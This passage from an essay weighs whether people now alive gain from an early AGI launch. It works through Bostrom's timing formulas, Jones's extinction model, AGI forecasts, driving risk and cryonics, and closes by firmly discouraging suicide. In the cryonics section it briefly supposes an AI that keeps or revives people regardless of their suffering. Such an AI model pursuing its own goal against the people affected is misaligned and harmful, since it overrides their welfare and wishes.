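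Other theorists keep unlimited value and change the arithmetic. According to *Evaluating the Infinite* (2025), some rank uncertain prospects without giving them numerical expected values. The paper proposes using different sizes of infinity, so that a 50% chance of playing the St Petersburg game is worth half as much as playing it for certain. Unless this theory also allows infinitely small probabilities, it must give up an assumption called continuity. Under continuity, if someone prefers an excellent life to an ordinary life and an ordinary life to death, some gamble between the excellent life and death is exactly as good as the ordinary life. If the excellent life is infinitely valuable, no such gamble exists, because any ordinary chance of that life, however small, is better than the ordinary life.

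### Ignoring very small chances

People can also keep value unlimited but treat very unlikely outcomes as impossible. In 1777 the French naturalist Buffon proposed ignoring any chance below one in 10,000, which he took to be roughly the chance that a healthy man of 56 would die within a day. This removes the St Petersburg problem, because all but the first few prizes are too unlikely to count.

The result depends on how finely someone divides the possibilities. In the earlier illustration of personal s-risk, each of the four routes had a chance below 0.1%, but together they came to 0.11%. A person who ignored everything below 0.1% would drop all four routes if they considered each separately, but keep the whole risk if they added them first. Any outcome can be split into versions that are each too unlikely to count, so the rule needs a principled way to group outcomes.

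Small risks also add up over a long life. A one-in-20,000 chance of death each day is below Buffon's threshold, but someone who faced it for a century would have an 84% chance of dying from it. The rule would have to apply to the total risk from a way of living instead of to each day's risk, and a person who expects to live for a thousand years could then ignore very few risks.

Anyone unsure whether to ignore remote chances can calculate the total with and without them. With a 60% chance of 1,000 good years, a 0.1% chance of 1,000 bad ones and a k of 100, the total is +500. Adding a one-in-a-billion chance of a trillion equally bad years changes it to −99,500. This second total depends almost entirely on a probability that nobody knows how to estimate, while the first depends on judgements that people can at least argue about, such as how rulers and AI systems are likely to behave.

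## Does the hope of a longer life justify launching AGI sooner?

A person whose life after AGI has positive expected value could still be better off if AGI came later or never. The decision to launch also depends on how long people would otherwise live and how much safer AGI would become if its developers waited. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom concludes that, for people now alive, even a high risk of catastrophe is often worth taking.

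### Surgery or Russian roulette?

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that countries should ban advanced AI worldwide. Bostrom answers that one could equally say "if nobody builds it, everyone dies", since without it everyone now alive will still die, most within decades.

Bostrom prefers to compare building AGI to risky surgery for a patient with severe heart disease, rather than to Russian roulette, as other writers have. Without a bypass operation, the patient can expect to live several more months, with a small but growing risk of death each day. The operation carries a much higher risk of immediate death, but a patient who survives it gains years of better health.

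In his simplest model, the choice is to launch AGI now or never. Without AGI, people live for another 40 years on average. A launch kills everyone with probability x and otherwise gives people 1,400 years. Launching raises life expectancy if (1 − x) × 1,400 is more than 40, or when x is below about 97%.

The general rule also allows for quality. Launching is better than never launching if:

x < 1 − (q₀m₁)/(q₁m₀)

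Here m₀ is the annual hazard without AGI (1/40), m₁ is the annual hazard after a successful launch (1/1,400), and q₀ and q₁ are the quality weights before and after AGI. If life after AGI is twice as good, the limit rises to 98.6%. If AGI adds only 20 years to people's lives, the limit is 33% at today's quality and 67% at twice today's quality.

Bostrom told a reader that it would be highly misleading to call a 97% risk acceptable based on this rule. The rule shows only that launching would raise life expectancy, and it assumes that people must launch now or never. A patient who could have a much safer operation next year might do better to wait.

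### How long would it be worth waiting?

Suppose launching AGI today has a 20% chance of killing everyone, and safety research lowers that risk by a tenth each year. Waiting a year then lowers the risk by about 2 percentage points. The average person has a 2.5% chance of dying during that year, but they miss out on a long life only if the launch would have succeeded, which is 80% likely. Waiting therefore also lowers their chance of a long life by about 2 percentage points, which roughly cancels the gain in safety. Each further year lowers the risk by less, so a long delay is not worth it.

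Bostrom gives a formula for the delay that maximises life expectancy:

t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)]

The initial risk is p₀, and r is the continuous rate at which it falls. If the risk falls by 10% a year, r is −ln(0.9), or about 0.105. The expression in square brackets is then 0.0261/0.0243, or 1.074. Its natural logarithm is 0.071, and dividing that by r gives an optimal delay of 0.67 years, or about eight months. If the expression is 1 or less, the best time to launch is now.

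Under the formula, the time to launch is when the risk has fallen to (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r), which is 18.6% in this example. Starting from 50%, that takes 9.4 years. A planner who repeated the calculation every year would get the same launch date, because in this model the target stays the same while the risk keeps falling. One reader had worried that such a planner would always find a reason to wait longer.

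The best delay is longest when safety research progresses at a moderate speed. If the risk starts at 20% and halves every year, the best delay is 2.6 years. It is under ten months if the risk falls by 99% a year, because the work is soon done, and zero if the risk falls by only 1% a year, because waiting reduces it so little.

Small differences in timing hardly matter near the best date. In the first example, launching immediately gives a life expectancy of 1,120 years, and waiting eight months adds less than a year.

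Bostrom then changes what the model counts. The table shows the best delay for three levels of initial risk, all falling by 10% a year.

| What the model counts | 20% risk now | 50% risk now | 80% risk now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| Years discounted at 3% | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years |
| Discounted years, twice as good after AGI | No delay | 6.7 years | 11.1 years |
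| The same, with diminishing returns | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years |

Discounting favours a later launch because it gives less weight to the distant centuries that people hope to gain, but nearly full weight to the risk of dying soon. A better life after AGI favours an earlier launch, and if that life would be much better, discounting does too, because a delay postpones the best years. Diminishing returns make people less willing to gamble the life they already have. With an initial risk of 5%, all four versions favour launching at once.

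The risk can still be large at the best launch date. In the last version, someone who starts with a 50% risk waits 8.4 years and then launches with a 21% chance of killing everyone.

The best launch date also varies from person to person. Under Bostrom's first formula, with an initial risk of 20%, someone with ten years left to live should want AGI now, while someone with 60 years left should want to wait about four years. Bostrom adds that giving extra weight to the worst off would make the best date earlier, because people who are old, sick or poor generally have less to lose.

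### "Swift to harbor, slow to berth"

Bostrom expects safety research to speed up once AGI exists, because researchers can then test the actual system and use it to help with their work. In one of his scenarios, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for the first 0.3 years after AGI becomes available, then at 25% a year for another year, and more slowly after that. The risk roughly halves over those first 1.3 years, which is also the best length for a pause before deployment, whether the initial risk is 20% or 50%.

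Bostrom also considers what developers should do if they can speed up work towards AGI. Suppose AGI would normally take another ten years, during which the risk would fall from 20% by only 5% a year. In his model, the best plan is to skip all ten years, then pause for 1.3 years before deployment. Nobody could build AGI overnight, but the example shows the reasoning behind his motto, "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He means that developers should move quickly towards AGI and then be ready to slow down before they deploy it widely.

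The case for hurrying depends on developers pausing before launch. If a rival is close behind, developers who hurry may give up years of safety research and then have no time for the faster research that was supposed to replace it. Bostrom suggests that the leading developer could use its lead to take extra precautions, but he puts any current lead at a few months.

He also models tests that developers could run during the pause, launching sooner if a system kept passing and later if it kept failing. In one scenario, testing lowers the average risk at launch from 22.9% to 20.6% but adds about 14 months of waiting. Testing helps only if the people in charge are willing to act on the results.

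Bostrom says that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. A badly designed pause might come too early, drive research into secret military programmes or turn into a permanent ban. The models assume a person-affecting view and give every year of life a positive quality weight.

### Risking extinction for higher incomes

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023; journal version 2024), the economist Charles Jones studied a similar gamble in which the main benefit is higher income. In his simplest model, AI makes the economy grow by 10% a year but adds a 1% chance of human extinction for each year people use it. Jones chose the 1% for illustration.

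Americans value a year of life at about six times what they consume in a year. A 1% chance of extinction is therefore as bad for them as losing 6% of their consumption, which is less than the 10% they gain from the AI. As people get richer, a year of life becomes more valuable relative to their consumption. When it is worth ten times what they consume, the risk cancels out the gain, and they should stop using the AI.

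How long people should use the AI depends on how quickly extra money loses its value. If each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being, they should use it for 40 years, which would make them 55 times richer but carry a one-in-three chance of extinction. If well-being instead approaches a limit as people get richer, Jones finds that they should stop after about four and a half years in a typical case, with 57% more consumption and a 4% chance of extinction. If the annual risk of extinction is 2% instead of 1%, they shouldn't use the AI at all under either assumption.

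When well-being has a ceiling, even infinite wealth isn't worth a large risk of extinction. But Jones finds that a large risk can be worth taking if AI also makes people live longer, because extra years don't lose their value the way extra money does. This helps explain why Bostrom's limits on acceptable risk are so high, since the gain he considers is more than a thousand extra years of life.

Jones's simplest model compares using AI with an economy that doesn't grow. *An Extension for EAs and a Summary for Non-economists* (Houlden, 2024), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, adds ordinary growth of 2% a year, which shortens the best period for using AI from 37 years to 15 in one example. The better people's lives would be without AI, the less risk it makes sense to take.

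### If surviving can be worse than dying

In both Jones's and Bostrom's analyses, survivors always gain from AI. As cousin_it objected, Bostrom compares only ordinary life, a very long life and death, and leaves out lives worse than death.

Readers disagreed about whether such lives belong with the "arcane" considerations that Bostrom sets aside. Even the reader who defended leaving them out thought some versions of the danger, such as a person's political enemies winning forever, might count as ordinary concerns.

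Some of these dangers also count as mundane under Bostrom's own definition, which covers any consideration that most educated people would understand and not find outlandish once they accept that the technology exists. A dictator who tortures prisoners clearly fits this definition, though threats between superintelligent systems do not. Leaving such outcomes out of a first model is reasonable, but adding them could change the answer.

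Bostrom did not make the following calculation, but it extends his rule to include a bad outcome. Let d be the chance that a launch kills a person, and s the chance that they survive into a life worse than death. The bad life lasts 1,400 years, as long as the good one, and each bad year is k times as bad as a good year is good. Launching is better than never launching if:

1,400 × (1 − d − s) − 1,400 × k × s > 40

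Dividing by 1,400 and rearranging gives:

d < 0.971 − s(1 + k)

Each percentage point of s lowers the limit by one point because the person loses the good life, and by another k points because they get the bad one. The table shows the highest chance of death at which launching is still worthwhile.

| Chance of a bad life (s) | k = 1 | k = 10 | k = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 97% | 96% | 87% |
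| 0.5% | 96% | 92% | 47% |
| 1% | 95% | 86% | None |
| 5% | 87% | 42% | None |

"None" means that never launching would be better even if AGI were certain not to kill anyone. With a k of 100, this is true when the chance of a bad life is above about 0.96%. With a k of 1,000, the threshold is below 0.1%.

Being able to leave a bad life makes a large difference here too. If people could leave after 40 years, a 1% chance of a bad life with a k of 100 would lower the highest acceptable risk of death only to about 93%. Discounting future years, by contrast, lowers this limit a lot. At a rate of 3%, the limit is 44% even with no chance of a bad life, because today's 40 years are then worth more than half as much as the 1,400. If there is also a 0.5% chance of a bad life with a k of 100, no risk of death is acceptable.

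Bad outcomes can also change the best launch date. In the first timing example, suppose a launch today also carries a 0.5% chance of a bad life with a k of 100, and safety research lowers that chance by 10% a year as well. The best delay then rises from eight months to more than 12 years. This assumes that safety research doesn't just replace fatal failures with near misses.

These figures don't account for people whose lives are already bad. Someone who expects 40 years of severe, incurable pain without AGI has more reason to want an early launch, especially if a bad outcome would leave them free to die.

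### Children and future generations

Jan Kulveit objected in the comments that people want their children to be happy and don't want the world to end, and that counting quality-adjusted years captures neither wish. Bostrom replied that people who love their children may prefer a later launch, but those who love their ageing parents may prefer an earlier one. He said the wish for the world not to end would need a separate analysis of extinction risk, which he had put off.

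Even a modest concern for later generations can push the best launch date back by years. One reader repeated Bostrom's calculation, assuming that people would give up 10% of their life expectancy for the sake of everyone who might live after them. In the example with an initial risk of 20%, the best delay for people now alive is eight months, which gives them a life expectancy of 1,120 years. The reader found that they could wait 11 years and still expect to live for 1,008 years.

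Waiting those 11 years would reduce the risk of extinction at launch to about 6%, compared with 18.6% after eight months, but about a quarter of the people now alive would die before the launch. The 10% sacrifice is only the reader's assumption, and people who cared less about the future would choose a shorter delay.

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, objected to the person-affecting view itself. If earlier generations had followed it, he argued, they would have gambled everything on tiny chances of immortality, and humanity would probably have died out long ago. Bostrom answered that he does not consider the view a complete account of ethics, but thinks it could have a place in a "moral parliament", where several moral theories share influence over a decision. He also argued that governments do far more for their present citizens than for people who might be born in the distant future.

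Habryka replied that caring less about future people is different from not caring at all. He expected almost any politician to be horrified if everyone became infertile, even if everyone alive stayed happy. This is a strong reason not to base a launch decision on Bostrom's models alone, since they give no weight to anyone born later.

In the models, a 97% chance that everyone dies also counts the same as the certain death of 97% of people. A reader pointed out that most people would be appalled by a plan to kill 97% of humanity so that the rest could live for 1,400 years. That plan would at least leave survivors who could have children, so anyone who cares about future generations should consider a 97% chance of extinction even worse.

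Bostrom replied that choosing people to kill may be morally different from letting technology advance, even if the expected results are the same. He added that some people object to very unequal outcomes as well as unequal chances. Both replies are reasons to treat the two cases differently, but neither makes the risk of extinction less serious.

### Other ways to live longer

The case for an early launch is weaker if people could live much longer without AGI. One reader complained that Bostrom models the progress of safety research in great detail but never estimates how likely medicine is to slow ageing on its own. Others suggested investing in cryonics or human intelligence, or using AI in medicine without building fully general and autonomous systems.

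Bostrom agreed that progress in longevity medicine would be a good reason to wait longer, but noted that it had been slow so far. In the scenario with a best pause of 1.3 years, suppose the initial risk is 50% and a medical breakthrough cuts everyone's death rate to one in 1,400 a year as soon as AGI becomes available. The best pause then rises to 6.3 years, or to about 15 years if the discount rate is 1.5% instead of 3%.

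Even a chance of a breakthrough in ordinary medicine lowers the risk of death that people should accept from launching AGI immediately. If someone has a 20% chance of reaching a life expectancy of 1,400 years through such a breakthrough, and would otherwise live for 40, their life expectancy without AGI is 312 years. The highest risk they should accept is then 78%, compared with 97% if there were no chance of a breakthrough. With a 50% chance, it is 49%.

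These figures still compare launching now with never launching. A person who expected medicine to improve soon could wait for the treatment and then for a safer AGI, with much less risk of dying in the meantime. Bostrom points out that people could reasonably wait longer even before they had the treatment, as long as they were confident that it was coming.

### Who should decide?

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström writes that Bostrom has influenced his views on AI more than almost anyone, but that he finds the conclusions of Bostrom's paper reckless. He expects Bostrom to reply that they are not recommendations but what follows from one moral view. Häggström rejects this defence because Bostrom chose to publish this analysis before one that includes future generations.

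The criticism is partly fair. Bostrom's subtitle, *Mundane Considerations for Existing People*, and his introduction both limit the argument to people now alive. But he sometimes omits this limit, as when he calls surgery the appropriate analogy for developing superintelligence.

Häggström also doubts that the models reflect what people want. He thinks the average person would find it absurd to be offered a life of 1,000 years in return for even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030. That is a guess, and people might answer differently after thinking about their own chances of dying from other causes. But he argues that it would be paternalistic to ignore their answers because they are supposedly confused.

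Häggström's last complaint is that Bostrom never mentions consent. He accepts that requiring everyone on Earth to agree would amount to a ban, but he thinks developers should at least have the support of a solid majority of the world's population. When Kulveit complained that the surgery analogy leaves out the patient's wishes, Bostrom replied that the patient would presumably make the final decision, and that analysing the consequences can inform a choice whoever makes it.

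An analysis of consequences can help people decide, but it doesn't give a developer the right to decide for them. A developer that launches AGI risks everyone's life, whereas a patient who agrees to dangerous surgery risks only their own. The people put at risk include healthy young people who, by Bostrom's formula, would often do better to wait.

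## What should people do differently before AGI?

People have more control over S, the chance of living until AGI arrives, than over anything else in the formula for V. How much their choices affect S depends first on how long AGI takes to arrive.

### When might AGI arrive?

Forecasts for AGI range from 2027 to the second half of the century. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, judged that AI was advancing at about 70% to 90% of the pace in *AI 2027*, its scenario of very rapid progress. Brendan Halstead, one of its forecasters, gave a 60% chance that by January 2030 a leading AI company would rather fire its human programmers than stop using AI to write code, and an 80% chance by January 2035.

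Three months later the group forecast much earlier dates. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the speed-up. In August, the group had put the chance of such a large speed-up by November below 4%, even in its most aggressive model. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028, assuming that nobody deliberately slows its development. They published in a hurry and warned that their modelling might contain errors.

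The group has changed its dates before. Daniel Kokotajlo's middle estimate moved from 2028 in April 2025 to December 2030 in January 2026, according to AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. He now expects AI to start rapidly improving itself in 2027. In *Quickly, There’s No Time*, the blogger Zvi agrees that dates should move closer, but he thinks AI able to replace human AI researchers is less likely than not to arrive in 2027. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, told Axios in December 2025 that AGI could be five to ten years away. He now expects it in two to three, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026). He has also acknowledged sometimes using urgent language to make governments and the public take AGI seriously.

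Many other experts expect a much longer wait. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) uses a demanding definition, in which AGI must outperform nine out of ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation at no more than five times the cost. The median expert surveyed gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The median for superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting events, was 2047.

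The panel may be underestimating the pace of AI progress. It also forecast the length of the longest software task that AI would complete 80% of the time by the end of 2026, measured by how long a human expert would need. The experts' median was 3.4 hours, and METR measured a system at 3 hours and 6 minutes in May, before the survey had closed. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated it most. AI experts underestimated it less, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. These results are a good reason to expect AGI before 2050, but they don't establish that the 2027 forecasts are right.

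### Who will live to see it?

The table gives the chance that people of different ages will be alive when AGI arrives on each of these dates, counting from 2026. It uses a simple model of ageing in which the annual death rate is 1% at 60 and doubles every eight years, so it is about 0.07% at 30 and 5.7% at 80. The model's results are close to American survival figures for older people.

| Age now | AGI in 2028 | AGI in 2039 | AGI in 2050 | AGI in 2065 |
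|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 99.8% | 98% | 94% | 78% |
| 60 | 98% | 79% | 45% | 4% |
| 80 | 88% | 26% | 1% | Almost none |

A 30-year-old has roughly a 65% chance of living until AGI, a 60-year-old 35% and an 80-year-old 13%, averaged over the expert panel's full range of dates, including its 20% chance of no AGI this century. If the panel and a date of 2028 are equally likely to be right, these chances rise to about 82%, 67% and 51%.

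The oldest people may also die before a treatment is available. If AGI arrives in 2028 and a treatment follows ten years later, an 80-year-old has about a 30% chance of living long enough to receive it, compared with about 81% for a 60-year-old.

Forecasts of AGI differ too much to justify a plan that works for only one date. Zvi warns AI planners against assuming that the crucial events will come after 2027, and against plans that fail if they do. The same advice makes sense for private life. A 60-year-old who spends their pension because they expect AGI in 2027 will be short of money if it arrives in 2050.

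### Is driving too dangerous?

A person who expects to live for thousands of years has much more to lose in a car crash. In *How much should we value life?*, Zerner starts with someone who expects to live another 50 years and values their life at $10 million. The risk of dying in a crash costs this person about $250 a year, which implies a 25-in-a-million chance of dying that way each year. If they instead expect to live 10,000 years, Zerner puts the cost at about $25,000 a year and concludes that driving is probably not worth it. Scaling the cost in proportion to life expectancy would give $50,000, since 10,000 years is 200 times 50.

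Zerner later lowers his first estimate from 54,000 expected years to 24,000. He had overlooked the chance of dying in a nuclear war or another disaster before AGI, so he cuts the chance of reaching it from 90% to 60%. He also cuts the chance that it turns out well from 60% to 40%. At $500,000 each, the 24,000 years are worth $12 billion, which he rounds to $10 billion. About one person dies for every 100 million miles driven on American roads, so the risk of death costs $100 a mile. (The post says $10, which is an arithmetic mistake.) For a careful driver with a quarter of the average risk, it costs $25 a mile.

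To make such caution feel natural, Zerner asks readers to imagine that they are about to get into a car with a drowsy driver and would otherwise live for 100,000 years. Most people would hesitate. But he also asks them to assume that no illness, war or AI disaster will kill them first, which real people can't assume.

Discounting almost eliminates the effect of a longer life on how much a risk of death costs. At 3% a year, 50 more years are worth about 26 discounted years and an endless life is worth 33. For someone certain of living forever at today's quality, the yearly cost of the risk from driving would rise only from $250 to about $320. If each year were worth $500,000 instead of $200,000, that cost would still be only about $800.

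A commenter pointed out that Zerner had left out discounting, and Zerner agreed that it might be the crux. He saw no good reason to care less about himself at 100 than at 28, though he felt more inclined to discount when the numbers reached trillions of years. The earlier arguments against pure time preference support his doubts about discounting. Diminishing returns to length of life are easier to defend, but they reduce the cost less. For someone with a 10% chance of living 100,000 years and a 90% chance of living 50, valuing a life by its length to the power of 0.74 lowers the yearly cost from about $50,000 to about $7,000.

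The cost of driving also depends on the bad outcomes. Zerner counts them as zero because he assumes that people would be free to leave a terrible future. Suppose the person with a 10% chance of 100,000 good years also has a 0.1% chance of an equally long bad life they can't leave. With a k of 100, this chance cancels the entire gain, and the cost is about what it was before anyone considered AGI. Nobody can estimate such a small chance accurately enough to know whether the cost is closer to $250 or $50,000.

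Caution has drawbacks too. The table shows how much life a person loses on average from a year's driving at 25 micromorts. It also shows the largest drop in that year's quality at which giving up driving would still be worthwhile, if an ordinary year has a quality of 1.

| Expected years after AGI | Average loss from a year's driving | Largest loss of quality worth accepting |
|---|---|---|
| 33 (endless life discounted at 3%) | 7 hours | 0.08% |
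| 540 (the first worked case) | 5 days | 1.4% |
| 10,000 | 3 months | 25% |
| 54,000 (Zerner's first estimate) | 16 months | More than the whole year |

For someone who expects 540 years, giving up driving would be a mistake if it meant losing a job they liked or rarely seeing their friends, because they would lose far more than five days' worth of life. Someone who expects 10,000 years has a stronger case for giving it up, but only if they trust that number. The choice also depends on how they would travel instead, because cycling on busy roads can be more dangerous per mile than driving.

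Precautions that require little sacrifice, such as wearing a seat belt, avoiding tired or drunk drivers and driving more slowly, are worth taking under almost any of these estimates. Anyone who makes larger sacrifices may have to keep them up until 2050.

### Healthy living or faster AI?

For most people, ordinary illness is a much larger danger than driving. In the simple model, a 60-year-old who lowers their death rate by a tenth avoids 1,000 micromorts a year, 40 times the risk in Zerner's driving example. A 30-year-old who does the same avoids about 74. Many ways to do this, such as exercising, treating high blood pressure and not smoking, also tend to improve the years before AGI.

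The LessWrong author ImmortalityOrDeathByAGI thinks that healthy living and work on AI safety are much better choices than speeding up AGI, even for the vast majority of purely selfish people. The author thinks speeding it up probably makes sense only for someone who values their own life above everything else combined and is otherwise likely to die before AGI arrives. This view assumes that people are more likely to survive AGI the later it comes, which the author admits may not always be true, since a delay might let less careful developers catch up.

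The simple model supports the author's view of speeding up AGI. Bringing AGI forward by a day lowers the chance of dying before it arrives by about 2 micromorts for a 30-year-old, 27 for a 60-year-old and 155 for an 80-year-old. In the first launch example discussed earlier, losing a day of safety research adds about 55 micromorts to everyone's risk. Of the three, only the 80-year-old gains, and only if a treatment for ageing follows quickly.

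The case for safety work is weaker for someone who is completely selfish. If a person's career lowers the chance that AGI kills everyone by one in a million, it lowers their own risk of death by the same amount, which is about the risk of a day's skiing. They could lower it more by having their blood pressure checked. The career also saves 8,000 other people on average, so it is easy to justify for anyone who cares even a little about others. A selfish person might still choose it because they enjoy the work or want to be the sort of person who helps.

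### Is cryonics worth the risk?

Cryonics companies preserve people's bodies or brains at very low temperatures after legal death, in the hope that future technology can revive them. Nobody has revived a preserved person. If cryonics works, someone who dies before AGI could still have a long life after it. Zerner gives the example of a person who dies in 2020 and wakes up in 2230. Missing those 210 years hardly matters if they then live for another 100,000.

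Zerner puts the chance that cryonics works at about 30%, so someone who has signed up loses only 70% as much by dying early. This lowers the value he puts on a life from $12 billion to $8.4 billion, which doesn't change his conclusions about driving. His evidence for the 30% is weak. He cites an estimate of more than 85% by the cryonics advocate Ralph Merkle, which assumes good preservation, advanced nanotechnology and no dystopia. He also cites 69 scientists who called success a credible possibility, though he notes that few of them were neuroscientists. His other evidence is that several people he respects have signed up.

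Even a much lower chance could justify the cost. Suppose a preserved person has, at the time of death, a 5% chance of waking up to 1,000 good years, which is an expected gain of 50 good years. If preservation costs $100,000 and a year of life is worth $200,000, the cost is equivalent to half a year of life. But revival could also lead to a life worse than death. If one bad year cancels out 100 good ones (k = 100), a 0.01% chance of 1,000 bad years cancels 10 of the 50 expected years, and a 0.05% chance cancels all 50.

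Age and the date of AGI matter here too, because cryonics helps only people who die before AGI. If AGI arrives in 2028, an average 30-year-old will very likely live until then, so their expected share of the 40-year gain is less than a month. An 80-year-old's expected gain is between four and five years if AGI arrives in 2028, and almost the full 40 if it arrives in 2050. Cryonics also wouldn't help people who die in an AI catastrophe that destroys the storage facilities.

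### Would only a kind future revive people?

Reviving cryonics patients takes effort, and they can offer almost nothing in return, so a society that didn't care about them would probably leave them frozen or throw them away. If only people who cared about the patients would revive them, cryonics would give patients access to the good futures and protect them from most of the others. Someone who is alive when AGI arrives has to live in whatever future follows.

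This argument is convincing for neglectful futures but much less so for the worst ones. A ruler who enjoyed cruelty might revive people to hurt them, although there would already be plenty of living victims. An AI that valued human life but not relief from pain might revive everyone it could because it considered death the worst possible outcome. The table uses invented probabilities for each future and for revival in it, and the last column multiplies them.

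| Kind of future | Chance of this future | Chance it revives a given patient | Chance of waking up in it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 60% | 50% | 30% |
| Neglectful | 10% | 1% | 0.1% |
| Cruel | 0.1% | 10% | 0.01% |
| Life preserved at any cost | 0.1% | 100% | 0.1% |

The odds of a good future against a neglectful one are 6 to 1 for someone alive at AGI and 300 to 1 for someone who wakes from preservation. The odds of a good future against the two worst ones are similar for both people, at 300 to 1 and about 270 to 1 respectively. Cryonics would therefore make a mediocre life much less likely, but it would not reduce the chance of torture relative to the chance of a good life.

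A society that is kind when it revives people could also become cruel later, which matters to someone who expects to live for another thousand years. Revived people would start without money or useful skills, and perhaps without any living friends, so they might depend heavily on their hosts. If they were revived by having their minds copied onto computers, they would also face the particular dangers of uploading, and the copies might not be the same people.

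Signing up for preservation is easier to reverse than most decisions about death. Members can cancel in light of new evidence while they are alive, though not after being preserved. Patients could also leave instructions not to revive them unless certain conditions hold, but no one can guarantee that a distant society would obey. A commenter made Zerner less sure that people could always leave a bad future, and he planned to investigate this before deciding whether to sign up himself.

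Cryonics looks better than living through AGI to someone who mainly fears a lonely or neglected life, but it offers little protection against an AI that keeps people alive no matter what. In either case, it isn't a good investment if preservation destroys the information that makes someone who they are, and whether it does is still the greatest uncertainty about cryonics.

### Could people return without being preserved?

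Some people speculate that a superintelligence could use recordings, writing, DNA and other people's memories to recreate dead people whose brains weren't preserved. If they are right, death would not guarantee a value of zero, which the formula for V assumes it does. The row for death would need its own value, because a recreated person might have a good life or a bad one.

There are good reasons to leave out the possibility of being rebuilt from records. Records capture only a small part of anyone's life, and many different minds could have produced the same letters and photographs. A person built from them might resemble someone who had died but still be a different person, as an identical twin is. In that case, the person who died would neither gain nor lose anything.

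If recreating someone after death did bring back the same person, it would probably make little difference to decisions made now. Nearly everyone dies eventually, so it would add a similar amount to the value of most choices, and nobody knows whether that amount would be positive or negative. But giving death a value of zero still depends on an assumption about personal identity as well as on medicine.

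### Fear of a bad future is no reason to end one's life

The calculation does not support ending one's life, even for a person who gets a negative value for V. Anyone having thoughts of suicide should contact a crisis line or a doctor now.

The estimates are far too weak to support a decision that can't be undone. People have to guess the chance of a life worse than death, how long it would last and how bad it would be, and a small change to any of these guesses can turn a negative total into a positive one. Many of the numbers used here to explain the calculation are invented. A small change in how Gooen discounted the future made his estimate about 240,000 times larger. Recent forecasts of even the date of AGI have moved by years, though that date is much easier to study than the motives of future rulers.

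Distress makes these judgements even less reliable. Depression can make a terrible future seem certain and a good one impossible to imagine. Many suicidal people recover and are glad to be alive. Someone who is suicidal about a future with AI may likewise come to see that future completely differently with treatment and time, even if the evidence about AI stays the same.

Staying alive also lets a person change their mind and their plans as they learn more. Over the coming years people will find out much more about how AI systems behave, who controls them and whether governments can make them safer. Death would rule out every good future along with the feared one, and would also take away the years before AGI.

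V also leaves out the effects on other people. When someone dies by suicide, family and friends can grieve for decades, and some face a higher risk of suicide themselves. People who feel like a burden often underestimate how much others would miss them.

The risks themselves can also be reduced. Researchers who take extreme suffering seriously, such as Baumann and DiGiovanni, look for ways to prevent it. Baumann's surrogate goals are one example, and Yudkowsky's advice on AI design has the same aim. People outside the field can support this work, vote for stronger safeguards or help someone else who is frightened. Nobody has to do any of this to deserve help, and a person in distress should look after their health first.
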